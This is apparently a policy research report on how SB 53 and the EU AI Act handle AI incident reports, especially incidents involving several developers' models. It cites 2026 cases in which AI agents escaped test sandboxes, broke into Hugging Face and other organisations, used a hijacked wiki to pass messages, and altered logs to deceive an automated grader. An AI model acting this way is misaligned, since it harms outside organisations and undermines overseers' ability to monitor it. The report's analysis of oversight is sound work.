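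| Access to three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic's | Intrusion into production systems; no customer data affected, according to Anthropic | Anthropic, in old test logs | Anthropic told the Commission before going public; no SB 53 report known | Anthropic's announcement and testimony |
| Access to outside systems, disclosed by August 2026 | Meta's | Intrusion into production systems | Unclear | None known | Few details |
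| Attacks on water systems, July 2026 | Witnesses disagree on whether AI was involved | Intrusions in Minnesota and other states | Unclear | No developer's report known | Conflicting testimony |
| Attacks split between models, 2026 | Anthropic's and unnamed open-weight developers' | Unspecified | Anthropic | None known | A general description at a hearing |

### The Hugging Face breach

The best documented of these cases is the breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and searched for the answers. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, did less, but they too ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data.

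Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, and again nobody saw a link. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, so they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

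OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact, but for several days they didn't realise that OpenAI's agents were Hugging Face's intruder. They found out by comparing passwords and a server name, which SB 53's "short and plain statement" wouldn't have to include. This was a relatively easy case because one developer had the logs of all the agents. If half of the agents had run on a rival's model, the two companies would also have had to work out which other company to contact.

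KQED cites a Bloomberg report that three models attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI reported two. The difference may come from a third, unreleased OpenAI model, which broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July using material the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI treats that break-in as a separate event.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June didn't stop the test. But the agents hadn't yet broken into Hugging Face's production systems, so the natural starting date for any reporting deadline is 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved. A five-day deadline under the EU's Code would then have expired on 25 July, and SB 53's 15-day deadline on 4 August.

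### Why California didn't expect a report

On 10 August, two California Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't explain which part of the definition wasn't met. He also said the public knew about the recent incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

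OpenAI's representative told the committees that he couldn't yet classify the breach legally because the company was still finishing its investigation. By then, three weeks had passed since OpenAI found out that its models were involved, so OpenAI's report would already have been late if the breach had been a critical safety incident.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. He replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information, and repeated that OpenAI's breach was below the threshold. His answer does not establish whether any developer had used the portal in the law's first seven months. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

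She also said the law requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is true only of the catastrophic risk branch. But the Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth branch, on deceiving the developer, could apply.

Cal OES took its position before some of the most relevant evidence was public. In July, Arnold and Llerena had written that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's technical report, published after the hearing, describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that an automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. OpenAI found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers, and it says the attempts it saw didn't affect the logs its monitors used.

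This strengthens the argument that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The report is also relevant to the hardest element of the fourth branch, a materially increased catastrophic risk, because OpenAI describes the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". The case for reporting the incident is therefore stronger than it was on 10 August, although a developer could still argue that cheating an automated grader isn't the kind of deception the legislature had in mind.

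Cal OES continued to defend the law's narrow scope in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. The governor's office added that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. Snow had earlier told the committees that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds.

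The spokesperson has a point about ordinary incidents. If a criminal tricks someone at an AI company into revealing a password, a report under an AI safety law won't teach the state much about AI. But in the Hugging Face incident, the company's own models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. That is much closer to the emerging risks that SB 53 was meant to bring to the government's attention.

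Another defence is that voluntary disclosure worked well enough. Bauer-Kahan criticised the law but thought the companies' own accounts were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She was probably right about the amount of detail, since OpenAI later published a long technical report and SB 53 requires only a few lines.

When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what to leave out. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study its models' behaviour only over the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation.

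### Did OpenAI have to report the breach in the EU?

On 31 July, senior European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission by 21 July, within a day or so of discovering its models' involvement in the breach.

It is less clear whether this counted as an incident report. The officials described it as bilateral contact, expected more information from both companies and were still considering whether to follow up "more formally". An initial report under the Code must contain seven items, and a briefing might have covered all of them or only a few.

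Legal commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

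The answer may differ between the two models. Küsters' argument is stronger for the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. However, OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards in an internal test. If GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to a serious incident, OpenAI would have to report the incident even if the other model caused most of the damage. Article 55 would be much harder to apply to an incident caused entirely by unreleased models.

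The Commission would also need to show one of the Act's four harms, such as serious harm to property. But the Code, which OpenAI has voluntarily signed, also covers cybersecurity breaches and unreleased models, so the Code is the best reason to think OpenAI had to report the breach.

### The hijacked German wiki

The Commission has confirmed only one report, which concerns a less damaging incident. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The public heard about the incident only after outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

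Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier later confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. But he wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

The date matters because Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything in public. If they knew then that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and if the Code's five-day deadline applied, the deadline would have passed before 5 September. OpenAI may have met it with a confidential report in August, or it may have filed only after the researchers published their findings.

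Nobody has explained which rule OpenAI was following either. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is hard to see which of the Act's four harms would apply. OpenAI filed a report even though it had reasonable grounds not to. It may have regarded the takeover as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, or it may have reported as a precaution.

Developers may not report every such case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to KQED. There is no known incident report about that escape. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the wiki case.

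### Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures

Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had published an account of the Hugging Face breach. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that the company had then searched about 141,000 logs from its hacking tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

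An outside company had been running the tests for Anthropic. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The real organisations had names similar to those of the invented targets, and Guru said the models believed they were still in the exercise. Anthropic stopped the tests, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review what had happened.

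The incident involved only one developer's models, but it shows how a second company can complicate the record. The testing company controlled the internet connection, Anthropic had the logs, and Guru didn't suggest that either noticed the intrusions when they happened. Guru said one of the models was not a frontier model. If she meant the term as SB 53 defines it, the law would not cover that model, whatever it did.

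The way Anthropic found these cases also supports making some incident information public. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES or the AI Office, and the authority had kept the report confidential, Anthropic might not have known to search its logs.

Much less is known about Meta. At the hearing, Snow named it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose AI systems had gained unauthorised access to real businesses' production systems during training or testing. He gave no details of the victims or the damage. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, hasn't signed the Code. The Code's deadlines therefore don't bind Meta.

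Meta isn't known to have reported an incident to the Commission or Cal OES, but that is weak evidence that it didn't. In late July, KQED noted that Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and several others hadn't disclosed any escapes, and warned that this didn't mean none had happened. Meta was on Cal OES's list within three weeks.

Anthropic's earlier espionage case differs because people deliberately misused its model. Guru said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against 30 organisations and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic shut the operation down, notified the victims, worked with authorities and published an account. SB 53 wasn't yet in force when Anthropic investigated the case in September 2025. Article 55 was, but no report to the AI Office is known.

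### The EU's inquiries by December 2026

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model providers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. So the information the companies gave the Commission in July had not answered all of the officials' questions. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

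By 6 December, the Commission hadn't announced a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales.

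The Act's research exemption is likely to be central to any case. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, while some lawyers doubt that the Act covers testing. Risk assessment is a separate duty from incident reporting, so the Commission could fine a company over the breaches without deciding whether it should have reported them.

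The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Two inquiries, each into a single developer, have already taken months.

### Incidents with several developers' models

None of the cases so far is a multi-developer incident, although the Hugging Face case involved a second developer's model. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). GLM 5.2 helped with the investigation and didn't contribute to the harm, so its developer had nothing to report.

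The clearest evidence of real attacks that used several developers' models comes from Guru's testimony. She said that attackers now divide their operations into small steps, give the simpler steps to less capable open-weight models and return to Anthropic's models to finish the attack. This method resembles the one tested in the 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B.

Guru described a pattern and didn't name any victims, dates or open-weight models. Anthropic may have reported some of these attacks confidentially, but no report is known. The open-weight developers probably didn't report anything. A researcher from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory pointed out at the same hearing that developers can't observe how people use an open-weight model after downloading it. So even if an attack caused enough harm to be reportable, Anthropic would probably be the only developer that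 knew about it.

In other attacks, it isn't certain that anyone used AI. Guru told the committees that intruders had broken into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in one night in July, with similar intrusions across seven states. He said there was no known use of AI. The Livermore researcher also discussed the July attacks. He cited an industry report that the attackers had used frontier models to study such control systems and plan how to damage them, but he didn't name the models.

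If he was right, one or more developers may hold useful logs about attacks on critical infrastructure, a category of harm under the AI Act. But an authority can't ask for those logs without knowing whose models the attackers used. A representative of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the hearing it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came from a frontier model.

Three other cases may have involved several developers' models, but the evidence for them is less firm:

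- **The Nx malware, August 2025.** Attackers reportedly hid malware in Nx, a set of programming tools, and the malware called on several companies' AI coding tools. Those tools may not all have run on different developers' models, because a company can build a coding tool on someone else's model. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, while the EU's reporting duty for model developers had begun only that month.
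- **The Mexican government breach, reported in early 2026.** Press reports linked both Claude and ChatGPT to it. Stolen data alone wouldn't make it reportable in California. Under the Code, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have to consider whether its own model had contributed, and a model that only refused the attacker's requests wouldn't have.
- **Moltbook, 2026.** On this social network for AI agents, agents running on different developers' models can reportedly meet and exchange messages. That creates the conditions for a multi-developer incident, but an authority would need a specific harm before it could ask who should have reported it.

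It isn't publicly established whether any developer reported any of these three cases to the AI Office or Cal OES.

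## What can the combined record show when one event brings several reports or none?

Even an official who could read every confidential report couldn't find the number of incidents by counting reports. If A and B both report the blackout, the count is one too high, and if neither does, it is one too low. Both errors can occur in the same year and partly cancel out, so a total can look plausible even if many incidents are missing.

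### What 120 reports could mean

Suppose 100 incidents in a year each involve models from three developers, and each developer has a 40% chance of reporting any incident its model contributed to. The authority can then expect 100 × 3 × 0.4 = 120 reports, but the number of incidents it learns about depends on how many of them cover the same incidents.

If the developers report independently, the chance that none of the three reports an incident is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the authority misses 21.6 incidents on average and learns of 78.4. If all three always make the same choice, perhaps because they all wait for press coverage, it learns of only 40. If their reports overlap as little as possible, it learns of all 100.

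| How the developers report | Incidents with no report | With one | With two | With three | Incidents the authority learns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 21.6 | 43.2 | 28.8 | 6.4 | 78.4 |
| Always alike | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| With the least overlap | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

An official who treated every report as a separate incident would count 120 incidents in all three cases, which is only 20 too many. But if the developers always act alike, that count includes 80 duplicates and omits 60 incidents.

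Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the average incident involved four developers instead of three, the expected number of reports would rise from 120 to 160, even if the number of incidents stayed at 100. It would also rise if developers became more willing to report. A newspaper could describe either change as a surge in AI accidents.

Matching the reports removes the duplicates if the officials agree on what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, asking when an incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The grid case could count as one incident, the blackout, or as dozens, one for each faulty switching cycle.

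### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Matched reports can also help estimate how many incidents are missing. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second sample. If 40% of the second sample have marks, the biologists probably marked about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

Two developers' reports can take the place of the two catches. Suppose A and B each reported 40 of the incidents that involved both their models, and 16 incidents are on both lists. The estimate is:

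N = (A's reports × B's reports) / incidents on both lists = 40 × 40 / 16 = 100

A reported 16 of B's 40 incidents, or 40%. If A also reported 40% of all the incidents, its 40 reports would mean there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 64 different incidents, so 36 would be on neither list.

This works only if A is no more likely to report an incident when B has reported it. In practice, a serious injury, a newspaper article or a call from the AI Office often prompts both developers to report. The overlap is then too large, so the estimate is too low. If 32 incidents were on both lists, the formula would give 50.

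The bias can arise even if each developer ignores the other. Suppose 50 of the 100 incidents are well publicised and each developer reports 70% of them, while the other 50 are obscure and each developer reports only 10%. Each list still has 40 incidents, but about 25 are now on both, and the estimate falls to 64. An official who knew which incidents were well publicised could estimate the two groups separately and get 50 for each. But the estimate for the obscure group would be unreliable, because very few of those incidents would be on both lists.

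If developers A and B informally agree that only one of them will file, few incidents will be on both lists and the estimate will be too high. With 8 incidents in common, the estimate would be 200, and with none, the formula gives no answer.

If 16 incidents were on both lists but officials recognised only 8 of the matches, they would get the same wrong answer of 200. Missed matches therefore make the estimate of unreported incidents too high. Including incidents that involved only A's model also inflates the estimate, because B could never have reported them. If 60 such incidents were added to A's list, the formula would give 100 × 40 / 16 = 250.

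A third list can help detect dependence between two developers' lists, but not a cause that affects all three. A public incident database wouldn't be a fully independent third list, because the EU's Code expects signatories to search such databases for incidents involving their models.

Capture-recapture also can't account for incidents that no developer had any chance of reporting, though it can correct for developers that sometimes fail to report. If there were another 50 incidents in which a firm like S fixed its software and told nobody, the two lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 150.

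For now, there are probably too few reports to estimate the number of incidents from the overlap between two lists. If there were ten incidents and each list included four of them, one shared incident would give an estimate of 16, and two would give 8.

### How one interaction becomes several unrelated faults

Suppose A, B and C all report the blackout. A describes an agent that switched a power line too often, B describes an agent that timed its trades badly, and C describes a summary that left out an alarm. If an authority publishes a tally by developer, the blackout will count as one incident for each company, perhaps under three different types of failure.

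In the tally, the event would look like three unrelated faults with three separate remedies. B might train its model to trade less often, for example, but the dispatch agent could get into the same loop with another company's bidding agent. No row would show the price signals that linked the two agents.

If developers A and B have 40 reports each, there may have been 40 incidents that involved both developers or 80 that each involved only one. An analyst can't tell which from the totals alone and needs to know which reports describe the same incident.

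Among incidents since 2015 involving the ten most frequently reported developers, older figures from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attribute 14% to OpenAI and 10% to Meta. The developer is unknown for almost half of all reported incidents, so an incident with one known and one unknown developer could look like the known developer's failure alone.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns researchers against treating a company's incident count as a measure of safety or blame. A company can have a high count because it sells many products, or because editors have named it more freely than other companies. The count can also change without a new incident when editors merge two entries for the same company.

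### What California's annual summary leaves out

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, a legal research site. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

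Removing the developers' names also removes the evidence that an incident involved two of them. As CalMatters points out, the public won't learn which models were involved. Aggregation removes the details that could connect two reports, such as the exact date and place. If the summary lists two power failures, a reader can't tell whether A and B reported separate failures or the same one.

Outsiders can't do the matching themselves, because the original reports are exempt from public records requests. Legislators may receive the reports, but possibly with trade secrets removed. A might want to keep secret the parts that describe how its agent exchanges messages with other agents.

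Cal OES could avoid much of this by matching the reports before it anonymises them. The act calls for information about incidents, not reports, so the agency could write that it had received 12 reports of 9 incidents, two of which involved several developers. However, the act does not require it to match reports. There are also so few frontier developers that even a short description of a shared incident might reveal which ones were involved.

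The yearly cycle could also cause double counting. Each summary covers the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the previous one. If A reports in November and B learns of its model's role only in March, the same incident could appear in two consecutive summaries. Reports from the public could add more duplicates.

Secrecy could make reports hard to match even within Cal OES. The agency must restrict "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. The provision follows a rule on developers' risk assessments, but its wording is broad enough to include incident reports. If one developer's model was in internal use and the other's was in a public product, the official handling the report on the public product might not have access to the other report. The agency would have to accept matching as a specific need to know.

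### Confidentiality and separate channels in the EU

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. Article 55 applies the same rule to what model developers submit. But Article 78 doesn't stop the authorities from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings, so it shouldn't prevent the AI Office from comparing A's report with B's.

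Confidentiality mainly prevents people outside the authorities from making the match. A, firm S and university researchers can't look up B's report, although any of them might recognise the blackout at once. The AI Office could ask B, without showing it A's report, whether its model was trading battery power that evening. But the Office would have to be careful about passing on A's messages or logs, which might be the only evidence B could recognise.

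The separate reporting channels are a bigger obstacle to matching reports. In the grid case, A reports to the AI Office, while the grid operator reports the outage to a national authority under the NIS2 cybersecurity rules. The operator's report probably gives the precise time, the substation and the damage, but may not mention AI. A's report names a model but may be vague about the equipment. These two reports complement each other best, but they might be harder to match than two reports from the same side of the incident.

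Once Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, national authorities may also pass reports from firms like S to the AI Office. The AI Office would then have more reports per incident and more duplicates to find, but also more information for matching them, since firm S knows where the incident happened, which product was involved and which model it used.

### Can the AI Office and Cal OES exchange reports?

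Neither law provides a routine way for the two authorities to exchange incident reports. SB 53 lists the bodies to which Cal OES may send reports, and the list doesn't include foreign authorities. It doesn't expressly forbid Cal OES from sending reports elsewhere, but a court could well read the list as complete.

The EU's rules are somewhat more open, since Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. No such arrangement with Cal OES is publicly known, and it is unclear whether a state's emergency agency would count as a foreign regulator.

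Cal OES can send reports to the federal government, which might be able to act as an intermediary by making its own arrangement with the Commission. Cal OES would first have to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. It would be simpler for A to send both authorities the same account and mention in each report that it had filed the other, though neither law requires this.

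If the AI Office and Cal OES did not exchange information, the AI Office could have A's report and Cal OES could have B's, and each would know of only one developer involved in the incident. Adding the EU and California totals would then count one blackout twice.

### How public databases group reports

The same problem arises with news articles in two public databases. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) decide by hand which articles belong together, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups them automatically.

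In the AIID, a "report" is a source document, such as an article or a company's statement, and an "incident" is the editors' record of what happened. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors add new sources about the same event to the existing record, along with any later lawsuit or investigation. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 3,000 reports for over 750 incidents, or about four per incident.

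According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor collects clusters of news articles and uses language models to identify which describe AI incidents or hazards. It adds new articles to an event for four days. For a new event, the software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries and uses a language model to determine whether any should be grouped with it. The OECD warns that articles published after the four days are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

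The Hugging Face breach is a good test of both methods because new details emerged for months. The AI Incident Database has one record of it, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports. The OECD's monitor has at least 12 records, dated from 20 July to 6 September, that are wholly or partly about the breach.

Some of those records would be hard to match from their summaries alone. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) doesn't name OpenAI, because nobody had yet identified its agents. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, while OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the attack to a test of a new mode for OpenAI's programming agent.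 These differences appear among 12 summaries of one developer's incident, so two developers' accounts of different parts of an incident could easily have less in common.

Late news doesn't explain every duplicate. On 4 December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two records with the same date for Bitcoin falling below $50,000 because investors feared that AI would break its encryption.

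The monitor also contains the opposite error. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face* (2026) combines separate incidents involving OpenAI's, Meta's and Anthropic's models. Readers of its summary could think that all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face. Anyone searching the monitor for multi-developer incidents might count this one, although each of the incidents it combines involved only one developer.

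Human editors can also create overlapping records, but they do it deliberately. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors can create one record for a large campaign and another for an important attack within it, even if both rely on the same article. They link the two records, so a researcher can avoid counting the attack twice, but a simple count of incident numbers would include both.

The AIID's editors also have software that suggests which existing incident a new article belongs to. It was about 94% accurate in testing, according to the AI Incident Database, and at that rate it would misplace about 7 of 120 reports. It would probably do worse with developers' reports, because news articles about an event usually describe the same harm, whereas A's and B's reports might describe different malfunctions.

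### How the databases name several developers

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has separate fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, and each can contain several names. *Incident 1633* lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as developers. During cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on the two companies' models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's model accounted for 17 of them, and nobody identified any resulting harm.

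That record still isn't good evidence of a multi-developer incident, because nothing in it suggests that the two models affected each other. The developer field shows that both companies' models were present, but it can't record whether they interacted or what each one did. A count by developer would add one incident to each company, even though one model took more than eight times as many actions as the other.

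A record can also omit a developer. According to the editors' notes on Incident 1604, OpenAI's agents tried to use another AI model to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. The record doesn't identify that model and lists only OpenAI as a developer. If the model came from a different company, the record is missing a second developer, though that developer's model may have done nothing harmful.

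The OECD's records have fields for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, but apparently none for the developer. In the record titled *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI appears only in the title and summary. The OECD's separate framework for incident reports includes a question about whether several systems interacted, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but the OECD's incident monitor builds these records from news articles.

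Neither database appears to publish a count of incidents with several developers. Counting AIID records with more than one entry in the developer field would greatly overstate the number, because editors also add general categories to that field to make similar incidents easier to find. Incident 1604, for example, lists OpenAI and two such categories, "large language model developers" and "AI agent system developers".

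The databases' totals differ widely. The AIID's numbering had reached 1618 when Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reviewed the 148 incidents added from May to July. The OECD's monitor had about 19,660 records in early December. Duplicates explain some of the gap, but the monitor also includes hazards that haven't harmed anyone, such as a speech by the head of MI6 about the dangers of AI.

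Even a database with no duplicates would reflect what journalists cover and what editors look for. Atherton explains that the AIID's latest batch has many incidents from Kosovo because he searched the local press there, and he warns against reading the cluster as a sign of how often such harms occur.

Both databases would probably miss the grid case if the press described it only as a blackout. The OECD's monitor draws only on news that its supplier has tagged as being about AI, and the AIID's editors need a source that establishes AI's involvement. If firm S later told a journalist about its dispatch agent, both databases might add the incident, but B's name would appear only if someone had also traced the bidding agent.

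## How do other industries report an event that involves several makers' products?

Patients often take several companies' medicines, and a car from one company may run driving software from another. Regulators of medicines and medical devices generally accept reports from every company involved and then try to match those about the same event. US car regulators used to do the same, but since 2025 they have usually wanted only one report per crash. EU data protection law lets companies that share responsibility for data agree in advance who will report a breach.

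| | Who files | How a report names other companies' products | How officials join reports | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (EU) | Each manufacturer whose device may have contributed | In a list of associated devices | By comparing the details | No public count of duplicates |
| Medicines (EU) | Companies and national authorities that learn of a case | Each drug has its own entry and a role | With case numbers, software and staff review | Software flagged 2.5% of reports in a global database as likely duplicates |
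| Automated vehicles (US) | Usually one company per crash | In the written account of the crash | With an incident number that the regulator generates | No public count, but the regulator warns of double counting |
| Data breaches (EU) | Each company responsible for the data, or the one they choose | No required field | No EU-wide method | No public count of duplicates |

### Medical devices

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a manufacturer must report a serious incident if its device caused it or could reasonably have caused it. According to MDCG's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), non-binding guidance from national regulators, the cause may be hard to establish when several devices and drugs are involved. A manufacturer should then assume that its device may have contributed, and must report if it is still in doubt.

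Suppose a patient receives an overdose from one company's infusion pump, which takes its readings from another company's monitor. Each company must report unless it can reasonably rule out its own device as a contributory cause, so both may have to report the same overdose. They don't have to settle which device contributed more.

The earlier EU guidance, MEDDEV 2.12-1, was more explicit. If an incident resulted from the combined use of different manufacturers' devices, each manufacturer was supposed to send a report. That guidance doesn't apply under the current regulation, but the rule on cases of doubt leads to much the same result. The second revision of the newer guidance, in January 2025, made only minor clarifications, according to QbD Group's *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released*.

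The manufacturer's deadline is normally 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. It runs from the day after any employee first hears of a potentially serious incident, even if the company hasn't investigated yet. Starting the clock this early works because a complaint about a device usually names the device, whereas news of the blackout in the grid case wouldn't name B's model.

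Doctors and patients can also report to the authority, which then informs the manufacturer. A manufacturer that reports an event and later finds it wasn't reportable can close the case as a "Final (Non-reportable incident)", so it risks little by reporting early.

The standard form has space for associated devices and their manufacturers, so an official who receives the pump maker's report can see that the monitor's maker should also file one. But nobody appears to have published figures on how often officials fail to match such reports.

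### Medicines

Companies and regulators exchange reports of suspected side effects in a common electronic format, E2B(R3). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together medicines regulators and the drug industry. Each report covers one patient and has a separate entry for each drug, including other companies' drugs. The sender gives each drug one of four roles:

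- suspect, if it may have caused the reaction;
- interacting, if the reporter suspects that it caused the reaction together with another drug;
- concomitant, if the patient was also taking it but nobody suspects it;
- not administered, for example if the patient was given the wrong drug instead of this one.

For example, a patient on a blood thinner may start an antibiotic from another company and begin to bleed. If the doctor suspects that the antibiotic strengthened the blood thinner, the report lists both drugs as interacting. It lists the patient's blood pressure tablets, which the doctor does not suspect, as concomitant. Each drug's role is normally based on the view of the doctor or patient who reported the reaction. A company that disagrees can add its own assessment alongside theirs.

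In the EU, companies and national authorities send these reports to EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency. The first organisation to send a report gives the case a worldwide unique number, and everyone who passes it on must keep that number. This prevents many duplicates, but if a doctor tells two companies about the same patient, each company may create a new case with its own number.

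The agency's software looks for duplicate reports by comparing details such as the patient's age and sex, the drugs, the reactions and the dates. Staff review the likely matches and combine confirmed duplicates into a "master case", which analysts use in place of the separate reports. The original reports stay in the database.

Published articles are a common source of duplicates, because several companies may read about the same patient and each file a report. For some widely used substances, the agency now searches the medical literature itself and enters the cases, so the companies don't have to.

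The World Health Organization's global database of adverse drug reaction reports also receives duplicates. Norén and colleagues (2007), in *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance*, tested a statistical method for finding them. The method found 63% of the known duplicates, and 71% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. Matching was difficult partly because countries remove patients' identities before sending their reports.

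In *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, Tregunno and colleagues (2014) applied a version of this method to reports from 2000 to 2010. It flagged 2.5% of all reports as suspected duplicates, but 5% of reports about deaths and 11% of reports based on published articles. Duplicates therefore seem to be more common for cases that attract more attention.

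National experts then checked the flagged reports and confirmed 86% as certain or likely duplicates in the UK, 64% in Denmark and 33% in Spain. All three national authorities already had their own checks for duplicates, but many of the confirmed ones were new to them, from 38% in Denmark to 89% in Spain. Even experienced regulators with a standard form therefore miss many duplicates.

### Automated vehicles

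The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Its order covers systems that do all the driving and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. The companies include carmakers, suppliers of driving software and operators of driverless vehicles.

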